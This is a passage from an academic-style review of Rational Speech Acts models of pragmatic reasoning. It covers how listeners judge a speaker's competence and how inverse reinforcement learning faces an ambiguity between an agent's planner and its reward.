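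The comparison with the noise model is also weaker than it looks. Picking one of four directions at random should be right about 25% of the time, so the noise model did worse than guessing. Its printed formula scores a move by the best exit reachable after it, however long the route. If agents can turn back, every move can still lead to the best exit, so all moves score the same and the level of noise makes no difference. That would explain why the model's noise estimates did not differ between the five agents. A noise model that penalized longer routes would have been a fairer comparison.

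The maze test also does not establish that the model recovers goals. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of the rewards, but they do not report how the estimated rewards compare with the true ones. Since the agents choose partly at random, even a perfect model would mispredict some moves.

Jacob and colleagues then applied the model to people, using the colour-naming data from the last section. Here the budget is the number of rounds of RSA reasoning behind the speaker's description. They sorted the pairs of players into six groups by how often they won, and fitted one distribution of budgets to each group rather than a budget to each player. The model fitted to the weakest group had only literal speakers, while those fitted to the stronger groups had a mixture of literal and pragmatic speakers. When they instead grouped the rounds of the game by difficulty,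 pragmatic speakers appeared only in the hardest group.

Inferred depth therefore correlates with skill in this game. But a pair's win rate also depends on the listener, and the model uses the same colour meanings for everyone. A speaker with an unusual colour vocabulary would lose more rounds and fit the pragmatic model poorly, even if she reasoned carefully about her listener.

The alternative model fixes depth at one round of reasoning and lets α vary between groups. Jacob and colleagues found its estimates of α less meaningful than the other model's estimates of depth, but the two models predict about equally well.

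| Prediction and grouping | Depth varies | α varies |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's target, by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Speaker's target, by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Listener's choice, by skill | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Listener's choice, by difficulty | 82.1% | 82.7% |

A purely literal model again does about as well on the speakers' targets, and it correctly predicts 80.4% of the listeners' choices. With roughly 4,700 test rounds, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the table gives little reason to prefer either model. Depth and α could trade off if they varied together, but neither model allows that.

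Chess is a better test of whether a fitted budget measures thinking, because the rules limit the time for each game. Jacob and colleagues modelled players as searching a tree of possible moves and found that the inferred amount of search rose with the time allowed and with the strength of the player and the opponent. The gain in accuracy was again small. When they grouped games by time limit, their model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, compared with 43.6% for the standard alternative.

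### Players who change strategy

Jacob and colleagues let the budget change from move to move, whereas Franke and Degen hold each person's type fixed. Franke and Degen found no sign that listeners improved during their experiment, but listeners in the 2012 study chose the pragmatic answer more often in later trials.

Assigning each player a fixed type can misdescribe a player who learns. For example, a listener might be literal for half the trials and Gricean for the rest, and get nine out of 12 right on each display. Under the fitted model, the odds would be about 5 to 1 that he is exhaustive rather than literal, even though he never used the exhaustive strategy, and the Gricean type would be far less probable than either.

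*An ACT-R model of resource-rational performance in a pragmatic reference game* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2025) simulates listeners who switch in this way. ACT-R is a general model of human cognition that also predicts how long mental steps take. Each listener starts a trial with a literal reading, which takes about one second. If two objects still fit, the listener may try the exhaustive strategy (about 3.5 seconds) or the Gricean one (about 4 seconds). If a strategy fails to single out an object, the listener becomes less likely to use it again. When the listener's patience runs out, they guess.

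Across 5,000 simulated listeners, complex displays were harder than simple ones, as they are for people. All the listeners had the same three strategies available, but those who persisted longer or dropped failed strategies faster chose the pragmatic answer more often. Duff and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated listeners improve more over a session than real ones do, rising from 72% to 95%. Still, the simulation shows that a low estimated depth may reflect impatience rather than a limit on someone's ability to reason about speakers.

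Studies of people's other abilities leave both explanations open. *Individual Differences in a Pragmatic Reference Game* (2022) found that abstract reasoning and the ability to suppress an intuitive answer predicted performance, but found no evidence for an effect of social skills. The later *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* found effects of both reasoning and Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others think.

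Researchers can also ask players how they decided. Mayn and Demberg (2023) argue in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* that a high score need not come from successful reasoning. In her dissertation, Mayn reports that players' explanations revealed strategies and stimulus biases that their scores had not.

An experimenter can also choose more informative tasks before anyone plays. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, rank planning tasks by how much each should reduce uncertainty about how far ahead a player looks and how much he remembers. They estimate this reduction by simulating players with different settings in each task and applying Bayes' rule to the simulated behaviour. No single task was best by every criterion they tried. The same method could pick displays for a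 reference game, but it would have to treat α as unknown too. Dubey and colleagues estimate only planning horizon and memory, not the corresponding noise parameter.

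## Listeners who judge how competent the speaker is

Listeners can use what they know about a speaker to decide how much to read into her words. If a careful flatmate says she ate "some of the cookies", there are probably some left, but a four-year-old who says the same thing may have eaten them all. An RSA model can represent this by having the listener infer the speaker's rationality, α, and the intended meaning together.

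### Judging the speaker and the object at once

Suppose that in the four-word game the three objects are equally likely, and that the speaker is equally likely to be random (α = 0) or fairly careful (α = 2). Both speakers say "blue" half the time when they mean the blue square. When they mean the blue circle, the random speaker still says "blue" half the time, but the careful one does so only a fifth of the time, since q is 0.8 at α = 2. All combinations of speaker and object are equally likely beforehand, so a listener who hears "blue" only has to compare these four numbers:

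| Speaker | Means the blue square | Means the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Random (α = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful (α = 2) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The values in the table add up to 1.7. The blue square accounts for 1.0, so its probability is 1.0/1.7, or 0.59. The random speaker also accounts for 1.0, so the probability that the speaker is the random one rises from 0.50 to 0.59. If the object then turns out to be the blue circle, only the right-hand column matters, and that probability rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the object turns out to be the blue square, the probability returns to 0.50, because both speakers were equally likely to call the square "blue".

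A listener who is certain that α is 0.89 also gives the blue square a probability of 0.59 after hearing "blue", so a listener's first answer doesn't show whether he is unsure how competent the speaker is or sure that she is mediocre, but his later answers can. After learning that "blue" meant the circle, the unsure listener gives the square only 0.55 the next time he hears "blue", while the certain listener stays at 0.59.

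A listener can learn something about α from words alone if he knows how often the speaker means each object. When the objects are equally common, he needs about 35 words to reach average odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the right speaker, or about 20 if he also learns the object each time. The bigger benefit of learning the object is that he no longer needs to know how common each one is. For example, a random speaker who means the blue circle and the green square 48% of the time each uses words with the same frequencies as a speaker with α = 2 who means each of them 30% of the time. If a listener hears 100 words from the random speaker and wrongly assumes that all three objects are equally common, he will typically favour α = 2 by about 55 to 1. He will then take "blue" to mean the blue square with probability about 0.71, although she means it only 8% of the time when she says "blue".

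If the listener had learned the intended object each time, about 13 mentions of the circle or the green square would have given him odds of 19 to 1 that the speaker was random, whatever he believed about the frequencies. Outside the laboratory, a listener can often get this kind of feedback by looking in the cookie jar, or by asking the speaker what she meant, as some machines do.

### An unreliable speaker

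Grodner and Sedivy (2011) showed early on that listeners interpret the same words differently when they doubt the speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes the experiment, which tracked listeners' eye movements as they followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". People usually look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short cup, because they assume that the speaker said "tall" for a reason. Listeners did so with a speaker who had no special introduction, but showed no sign of it with a speaker whom the experimenters had described as having an impairment that caused language and social problems. This second speaker also misnamed objects and gave redundant descriptions.

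The listeners could have been reacting to the description or to the behaviour. When Grodner and Sedivy left out the description and the speaker merely used too many adjectives, the effect disappeared. Gardner and colleagues (2021) also left out the description, but their speaker omitted necessary adjectives and misnamed objects as well. Listeners then showed no detectable advantage from the contrast between the cups. Behaviour alone can therefore be enough to produce the effect, though some kinds of odd behaviour matter more than others. Competent speakers often use unnecessary adjectives, so a listener learns little about competence from hearing one.

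### The same message from a child and an adult

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, tested whether people read less into a message from a child. They arranged coloured shapes as in Franke and Degen's simple display, for example a red square, a red triangle and a third object that isn't red. The speaker has a message for "triangle" but none for "square", so the pragmatic answer to "red" is the square. Participants divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely each was to be the one the speaker meant. Each participant completed 24 trials, including eight critical trials like this one.

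In the first experiment, 40 participants believed that the messages came from an adult in an earlier study. Another 39 believed that four-year-olds at a local kindergarten had chosen them while pretending to be scientists talking to an alien. The square received 70.8 points on average when the speaker was an adult and 57.3 when it was a child. Participants may have been making allowances for the alien, so Mayn and colleagues ran a second experiment with 160 people that left out the alien and included photographs of a four-year-old. The averages were closer, at 70.7 and 62.2, but the interval around the estimated effect still excluded zero. When a message fitted only one object, ratings were close to 100 for both speakers, so participants trusted the child to send a true message.

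To model these results, Mayn and colleagues assume a listener who is unsure which of two speakers he is dealing with. One always picks the best message, and the other picks any true message at random. The listener gives the first speaker a weight of λ and the second a weight of 1 − λ. Either speaker must send "red" for the square. Only the random speaker would send it for the triangle, and she would do so half the time. After "red", the square therefore has a probability of

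1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ)

This value is 1 if the listener is sure the speaker is perfect and 2/3 if he is sure the speaker is random. The averages for the child are below 2/3, so no λ can produce them. The adult average of 70.7 corresponds to a λ of only 0.17, which would mean people have very little faith in other adults.

The averages are misleading because they combine people who reasoned about the speaker with people who didn't. In the second experiment, 33 of the 80 participants with an adult speaker and 35 of the 80 with a child said they had guessed between the two red objects. Those who explained their answer by referring to the messages the speaker could have sent gave the square 85.2 points for an adult and 76 for a child. These ratings correspond to a λ of 0.65 and 0.37, and seem more plausible estimates of what a reasoning listener believes.

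Even these estimates assume that the listener calculates correctly. Some participants apparently estimated the percentage chance that the speaker hadn't thought carefully and gave the triangle that many points. Mayn and colleagues note that this is a mistake, because a random speaker who meant the triangle would still send "triangle" half the time. A rating of 75 for the square could thus come from a listener who makes this mistake with λ = 0.75, or from one who applies Bayes' rule correctly with λ = 0.33. To find out what people believe about a speaker, an experimenter would have to ask them separately how the speaker would choose a message.

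### A speaker who really is random

More participants gave each red object 50 points when the speaker was a child. Perhaps they decided that the child chose at random, and missed that even a random speaker sends "red" twice as often for the square as for the triangle. Or they may have put less thought into the message because it came from a child. Mayn and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

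In a follow-up, *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) removed the uncertainty about the speaker. They told participants that a simple computer program picked any true message at random, and had them practise choosing messages as the program would. If the program is equally likely to refer to each object, the correct rating for the square is now about 67. Of the 79 participants in the analysis, at least 65% in each group consistently gave ratings near 50. Only one participant reliably gave ratings near 67 in the first half of the experiment, and five did in the second. According to an earlier abstract, *Not as rational as RSA predicts*, only one of those five explained the rating in terms of the alternative messages. Six participants expected the program to choose sensibly, despite the instructions.

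About half the participants also received training between the two halves. They marked every message that was true of each object, and the program told them whether they were right. In the second half they marked 95% of the messages correctly, yet their ratings did not move reliably towards 67. They knew which messages were available but didn't use this knowledge to interpret the one they received.

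This makes it harder to interpret Franke and Degen's "exhaustive" listeners, whose choices fit a belief that the speaker picks true messages at random. People who have been told that the speaker does this mostly don't make those choices. Either the exhaustive listeners had some other reason for choosing the pragmatic answer, or people reason differently when they choose an object than when they distribute points.

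The ratings of 50 can also be defended, because the instructions didn't say how the program's objects were selected. A participant might have assumed that an object with two possible messages comes up twice as often as an object with one. The triangle would then be twice as likely as the square beforehand, which exactly cancels the 2 to 1 evidence for the square. Mayn and colleagues doubt that many people held such a complicated belief, but they can't rule it out from the ratings. They suggest telling participants that all objects are equally likely and checking whether fewer of them answer 50.

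In her dissertation, Mayn (2026) favours an effort-based explanation in which listeners are less willing to work out an implied meaning if they think the speaker is not competent or cooperative enough to have intended one. She also reports from two kinds of experiment that people quickly adapt their interpretations to a particular speaker during an interaction. People differ in how they adapt, partly because they start with different beliefs and partly because some generalise more readily from one speaker to another.

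In the four-word game, a listener who starts out 50% sure that the speaker is random becomes 71% sure after learning that she called the circle "blue". A listener who starts out 10% sure reaches only 22%. Two people with different initial beliefs can therefore have the same conversation and interpret the next remark differently without either making a mistake.

### Separating what partners mean from how they say it

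The λ model has only one way to describe a less competent speaker. Wu and Cai propose a rational interlocutor model with three parameters for what a listener believes about a partner. Identity (Π) covers what the partner is likely to mean and which form she normally uses for it, so that a British speaker calls an engine cover a "bonnet" and an American calls it a "hood". Fidelity (Φ) is the probability that her words keep to that normal form. Knowledge (Λ) is the probability that her message is one that a knowledgeable person of her kind would mean. In the version they use for their illustrations,

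P(u | m) = Φ · (forms close to the normal one) + (1 − Φ) · (any form at random)

P(m) = Λ · (typical messages) + (1 − Λ) · (any message at random)

The listener multiplies the two, following Bayes' rule. Take the sentence "the mother gave the candle the daughter", probably a slip for "gave the candle to the daughter". In one of Wu and Cai's illustrations, the words favour the literal reading by about 70 to 1 if Φ is 0.92, but only by 4 to 1 if Φ is 0.18. If the corrected reading is ten times as plausible in advance, the listener favours the literal reading by 7 to 1 for the first speaker and the corrected reading by 2.5 to 1 for the second.

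We can't infer both fidelity and knowledge from a single interpretation, because it depends on their product. The same ratio of 2.5 to 1 could come from a listener who gives the speaker a fidelity of 0.92 but finds the literal message about 175 times less plausible. To separate the two, Wu and Cai propose measuring reactions to different kinds of errors. If identity stays the same, surprise at an ungrammatical form depends only on Φ, and surprise at an absurd message depends only on Λ. They cite a Dutch study by Hanulíková and colleagues (2012) in which a grammatical error produced the usual late brain response when a native speaker made it, but not when a speaker with a Turkish accent did. The response to nonsensical content didn't differ reliably between the two speakers. We would expect these results if listeners doubted the second speaker's grammar but not her knowledge of the world.

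Fidelity can also be confused with the width σ of the blur in the normal forms, which Wu and Cai fix at 0.45 in this illustration. A speaker with Φ = 0.92 and σ of about 0.83 produces the same 4 to 1 odds as one with Φ = 0.18 and σ = 0.45. Testing messages that are further apart distinguishes the two, because blurring mostly confuses similar messages, just as a strong accent may make "ship" sound like "sheep" but not like "elephant". If the distance between the messages doubles, the low-fidelity speaker's words still favour the right message by only about 4 to 1, but the blurred speaker's words favour it by almost 70 to 1.

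A fourth parameter, ω, is harder to estimate. It measures how much the listener takes the particular partner into account instead of assuming a typical one. Suppose a typical partner has a fidelity of 0.85. A listener who gives full weight to a belief that Φ is 0.60 acts exactly like one who gives half weight to a belief that Φ is 0.35, because 0.60 is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85. Wu and Cai acknowledge that data from one partner can't separate Φ from ω when the normal forms are the same. They argue that data from several partners can, because ω scales every effect of the partner. That is true only if different listeners hold the same beliefs. Otherwise, a listener who gives half weight to extreme beliefs about all partners behaves like one who gives full weight to beliefs that are half as extreme. Asking listeners to rate each partner's reliability, which Wu and Cai suggest for another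 purpose, could help distinguish these listeners.

How people speak to a partner is also evidence, because the model assumes that a partner whose words are unreliable also understands less reliably. The model predicts that speakers add more detail as the partner's fidelity falls, until extra words no longer help enough to be worth the effort. After that, they add less. The same amount of detail can therefore correspond to two different fidelities. The assumed link between speaking and understanding may also be wrong for some partners, such as a voice assistant that speaks fluently but mishears.

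Wu and Cai chose the values of these parameters to illustrate their predictions and did not fit any of them to data. For example, they set fidelity to 0.35 for both children and second-language speakers. They also attribute the result of the child experiment to low fidelity, but their formula doesn't fit it well. A low-fidelity speaker sends any message at random, including false ones, so listeners should have doubted the child's unambiguous messages too, but they trusted them almost completely. (Mayn and colleagues excluded people who averaged below 80 points on those trials, 12 with the child speaker and 7 with the adult in the second experiment, so they may have removed some who did have such doubts.) Participants seem to have seen the child more as a speaker with a low α, who says true things without choosing among them carefully.

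### When the clue to competence is wrong

Listeners in these studies often judged competence by the speaker's age, accent or introduction, and such clues can be wrong. The four-year-old in the child experiment was part of a cover story, so the ratings show what adults believe about children, not whether the belief is accurate. Labels can also mislead people. Wu and Cai describe a study by Pearson and colleagues (2006) in which people reused a computer's words more often when the start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it presented it as an advanced one, although the two systems behaved identically. Wu and Cai expect their profile of artificial partners, with reliable grammar but doubtful knowledge, to become outdated as language models improve and people's beliefs about them change.

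Accent can affect judgments that have nothing to do with language. Kinzler and colleagues (2011) had four- and five-year-olds watch two people silently demonstrate what an object was for. The children more often believed the one who had earlier spoken with a native accent. Corriveau and colleagues (2013) found that children of the same age gave more weight to a speaker's record of naming things correctly than to her accent, but three-year-olds did not.

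A listener with a strong but wrong belief about the speaker may need many observations to correct it. Suppose a listener in the four-word game is 95% sure that the speaker is random, but she has α = 2. On average, he must learn which object she meant in about 15 mentions of the circle or the green square before he considers a random speaker and an α = 2 speaker equally likely. If he never learns which objects she meant, and is also unsure how common they are, he may never find out that he was wrong.

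Scontras and colleagues' warning about describing a speaker's rationality to participants applies here too. A participant who reads that a four-year-old sent the messages may wonder why the experimenters mentioned it, and conclude that they expect him to trust the messages less. When Mayn and colleagues mentioned the child without an alien or photographs, they found only a weak trend. They believe participants couldn't imagine the child vividly enough. But the photographs also made it more obvious that the speaker's age was supposed to matter, so the stronger effect with photographs doesn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter can reduce this problem by leaving out the description, letting participants watch the speaker choose words for objects they can see, and then testing how they interpret an ambiguous word.

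## The planner and reward ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning

A listener who misjudges a speaker can sometimes correct the mistake by checking the facts, for instance by looking in the cookie jar, but a guess about what somebody wants is harder to check. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that makes such guesses from an agent's behavior. An IRL program infers a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each action in each situation. Scientists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it to train machines on tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to copy a demonstrator doesn't need the inferred reward to be true. The reward does need to be true if the aim is to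 learn a person's preferences.

The program needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

where s is the situation, a is an action, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. This is the RSA speaker's formula, with actions in place of words, Q in place of usefulness and β in place of α.

Researchers have known since the early papers on IRL that several rewards can fit the same behaviour. For an agent who follows this formula, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q values, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the odds. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reviews this ambiguity and the conventions researchers use to settle on one reward. All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses.

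### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy π, which is a complete account of what the agent does in every situation. It covers everything about how the agent gets from wants to actions, including foresight, biases and bad habits, so

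p(R) = π

They also suppose that the observer already knows π exactly. He can predict every action, so further observation can't teach him anything, and his only remaining task is to split π into p and R. Their first theorem is that π puts no limit on R, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns π.

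Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that he wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit his behaviour just as well:

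| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and this is simply what he does |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to do each thing he did, including finishing late |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He hated each thing he did, and did it for that reason |

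A helper who thought the student wanted nothing, or wanted exactly what he did, would see no reason to help him, while one who thought the student hated everything he did would try to stop him from doing any of it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also state how badly a machine could serve someone whose reward it can't identify. They measure this by regret, which is the reward the person loses because the machine follows its policy instead of the best one. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, for any policy there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

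Comparing a reward with its negative shows why. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward for which the best and worst policies differ by M. If the machine's policy is worse than the best by x under R, it is better than the worst by M − x. Under −R, the best and worst policies swap, so the same policy has regret M − x. Since x and M − x add up to M, the policy's regret is at least M/2 under at least one of the two rewards.

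This is a worst case over all possible rewards, including many that no human has. A machine can do much better if its designers treat some rewards as implausible, but they can't justify doing so from the behaviour alone.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

We can usually get around theorems like this one by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but we can still make good predictions by choosing a smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simplicity does not work for planners and rewards. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

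Any program for a pair that fits the behaviour can be made to produce π by adding a step that applies the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complicated than π, because each needs only a program for π and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

The negated pair causes a similar problem. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and add an instruction to the planner that reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

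Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong pairs. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a true pair that needs 100 more bits than a degenerate one is about 10³⁰ times less probable at the start. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, so no data can change that ratio.

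They offer this last step as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A true planner has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the shift seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We cannot work out what each item was really worth to people just from knowing exactly what they paid. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

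At best, the true pair would tie with the degenerate ones on length, even if goals are often the shortest way to describe behaviour. "She is walking to the station" is shorter than a list of her steps, but a degenerate pair's program can use the same shortcut by computing π from the true goals and then outputting a reward with no goals in it.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can apply a planner to a reward or reverse a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and how short the program must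 be is a matter of intuition. Their proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible if the language makes these operations easy. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this mild condition.

Not everyone would regard something close to the indifferent planner as degenerate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns learned from their society, and construct preferences along the way. It argues that Occam's razor favours this account, which needs no basic mechanism for maximising utility. The theory doesn't claim that people want nothing, but it shows that a preference for simplicity can lead researchers away from the idea of a fixed reward.

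Looking inside the agent might help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob's confident play suggests that his is even stronger. She calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want Bob's money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from a variable named after the cards or one named after Bob's behaviour. But we would still have to know that the names mean what they seem to mean, which is again a problem of interpretation.

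### Speakers as planners

In an RSA model, the reward corresponds to the intended meaning. The planner corresponds to α, recursion depth and the rule for choosing words, which together turn a meaning into speech. If the planner could be any function, the theorem would apply directly, and "blue" might mean the green square. RSA allows only a small family of planners, so the earlier games show limited versions of this ambiguity.

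In RSA, the indifferent planner corresponds to a speaker who chooses words at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on what she means. Such a speaker can fit the recording from the four-word game perfectly, but a listener learns nothing about what she means. Even a speaker with α = 0 is more informative, because she says "circle" only when she means the blue circle. RSA rules out the speaker who ignores meaning by assuming that people say true things.

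The greedy planner corresponds to a speaker who says "blue" because she enjoys saying it in that situation. A model could represent her with utterance costs that depend on both the word and the meaning, and with enough of these costs it could fit any speech. The basic RSA model instead gives each word the same cost for every meaning.

The negated pair becomes an identity in the speaker's formula:

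exp(α · U) = exp((−α) · (−U))

A speaker with reversed aims who prefers the words that serve those aims worst talks exactly like a helpful speaker. In the earlier two-pin example, reversing the aims amounts to swapping the pins. A speaker with α = 2 who means the small pin says "small" 16 times out of 17, and so does a speaker with α = −2 who means the big pin. A listener who considers these two speakers equally likely, and the pins equally common, learns nothing from the word about which pin she means. If he is 95% sure that she is the helpful speaker, "small" means the small pin with probability 0.90.

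*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds the same symmetry when experts compare pairs of options. Each expert has a trust parameter, which works like α and is negative for someone who tends to prefer the worse option. The comparisons leave the reward's scale, its sign and an added constant undetermined. They can show that two experts' trust parameters have opposite signs, but not which one is positive, because reversing the signs of the reward and every trust parameter leaves all the predictions unchanged. Knowing that one particular expert is trustworthy would determine the signs for all of them. RSA models fix the sign in advance by requiring α to be at least 0 and assuming that speakers want listeners to understand.

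### What fixes the scale

In IRL, an observer can also explain the same behavior with larger rewards and a less reliable agent. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this problem for players whose choices depend on Q/τ, where τ measures how random those choices are. Doubling both the rewards and τ leaves the players' behavior unchanged, so a careful player in a low-stakes game looks the same as a careless player in a high-stakes game.

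An RSA speaker with strict word meanings doesn't have this freedom, because her utility is the logarithm of a probability, and the literal listener's probabilities have to add up to 1. Scontras and colleagues write the speaker's formula in a way that makes this easy to see. If all states are equally likely and words cost nothing, a true word has a weight of

(1 / n)^α

where n is the number of states in which the word is true. For "circle" n is 1, and for "blue" it is 2. These are counts, so nobody can stretch them to make up for a wrong α. Graded word meanings bring some of this freedom back, as they did with the flatmate's "some".

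Part of the scale is still a matter of definition, because a speaker who cares twice as much about being understood but responds half as strongly to what she cares about will choose the same words. RSA combines both in α. If participants in an experiment choose better words when the prize is larger, α rises, but the experimenter can't tell from their words whether they have become more rational or more motivated. This is another reason to heed Scontras and colleagues' warning against interpreting α directly.

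A wrong noise parameter also has different effects in the two fields. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who knows an agent's full behaviour but assumes the wrong β will still rank all policies correctly. The mistake only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect the agent's inferred preferences. The object a speaker means has no scale that could absorb the error. In the four-word recording, a wrong α instead distorted the estimate of how often the speaker meant each object, and therefore the interpretation of "blue".

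Armstrong and Mindermann use the term normative assumptions for beliefs about an agent's rationality or goals that observation alone can't justify. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. RSA's own normative assumptions are that the speaker and listener share a lexicon, that the speaker imagines a literal listener who uses it, and that she wants that listener to find the right object. The counts in the formula above have no fixed values unless the lexicon is shared, and the sign of the utility is unknown unless we assume the speaker is cooperative.

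### Learning the planner

An observer trying to infer a person's rewards benefits more from knowing how the person plans than from the person being rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), the larger of two rewards may lie on either side of a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole in both cases, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from her than from the rational person.

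Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn both an agent's planner and its rewards from its behaviour. They simulated agents in small grid worlds with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to temptations. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar worlds. They also assumed either that the rewards in some of the worlds were known or that the agent was close to optimal. When they assumed the agent was close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then let it adjust both its planner and its rewards.

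They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. The average score was 89.5% of the maximum when some rewards were known, 86.4% with the near-optimal start, and 2.6% with neither.

The network that scored 2.6% nevertheless predicted the agents' behavior better. In new worlds with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network with the near-optimal start. A researcher choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the network with the useless rewards. The ambiguity described by the theorem thus occurred in an actual learning system, although the agents were simulated and human biases may be harder to learn.

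An observer who is only slightly wrong about how an agent plans can still infer a badly wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines errors about how much an agent discounts delayed rewards. Suppose the observer assumes that each step of waiting reduces a reward to 90% of its value. Losing 9 now and gaining 10 one step later would then be worth nothing to the agent, so the observer can include such trades in the inferred reward, at any size, without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the true figure is 95%, the trade is worth 0.5, and a version 1,000 times as large is worth 500, which could outweigh everything else the agent wants.

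Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. They add that this may not hold if the observer can rule out enough rewards in advance. Reference games rule out enough by design. The speaker can mean only a few distinct objects, and a one-word utterance involves no delay, so a slight error in α causes a slight error in the listener's probabilities.

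Recent papers have found the same ambiguity in other kinds of data. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people say which of two options they prefer, and their answers depend on how good the options are, how much attention they pay, and a default, such as a habit of clicking the option on the left. For any set of rewards, some set of defaults fits the answers exactly. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time, A may be better, or B may be better but A always appears on the left. The paper concludes that neither a larger model, nor a prior, nor more answers of the same kind can solve this problem. An experimenter can at least measure the habit of clicking on the left by swapping the positions of A and B.

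*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still assumes that some players are approximately optimal. It also looks only for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true one. Even that is sometimes impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

### Does language escape the problem?

The ambiguity between planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe seems to arise for word meanings too. Speakers of English already agree on what "blue" means, which seems to give language an advantage here, but they learned this from other people's speech, which also depends on those people's planners. If everyone calls the small pin "small", a child could conclude that "small" means small and that people are helpful, or that "small" means big and that people always say the opposite of what is true.

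But a child who drew the strange conclusion would still use the word as everybody else does. She would pick up the small pin when she heard "small", and ask for the "small" one when she wanted it. If people in a community always say the opposite of what their words mean, it is hard to see what gives the words those meanings. A convention can fix how people use a word without settling which part of that use comes from the lexicon and which from the planner. The careful and the casual flatmate were a smaller example of the same problem. The division matters only when the situation changes, as it did when the flatmate could no longer say "all".

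Children and researchers also sometimes know what a speaker is talking about before she speaks, which corresponds to the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Someone who has often seen which words people use for the blue circle can estimate these frequencies and apply Bayes' rule to new utterances without knowing anybody's α. Knowing the object also makes it possible to identify the speaker with the weighted die, because her words don't change with the object. An IRL observer rarely knows the reward in advance, since nobody can point to a reward and ask the agent to act on it. The same speaker also expresses many different meanings, whereas an agent in IRL usually has a single reward throughout.

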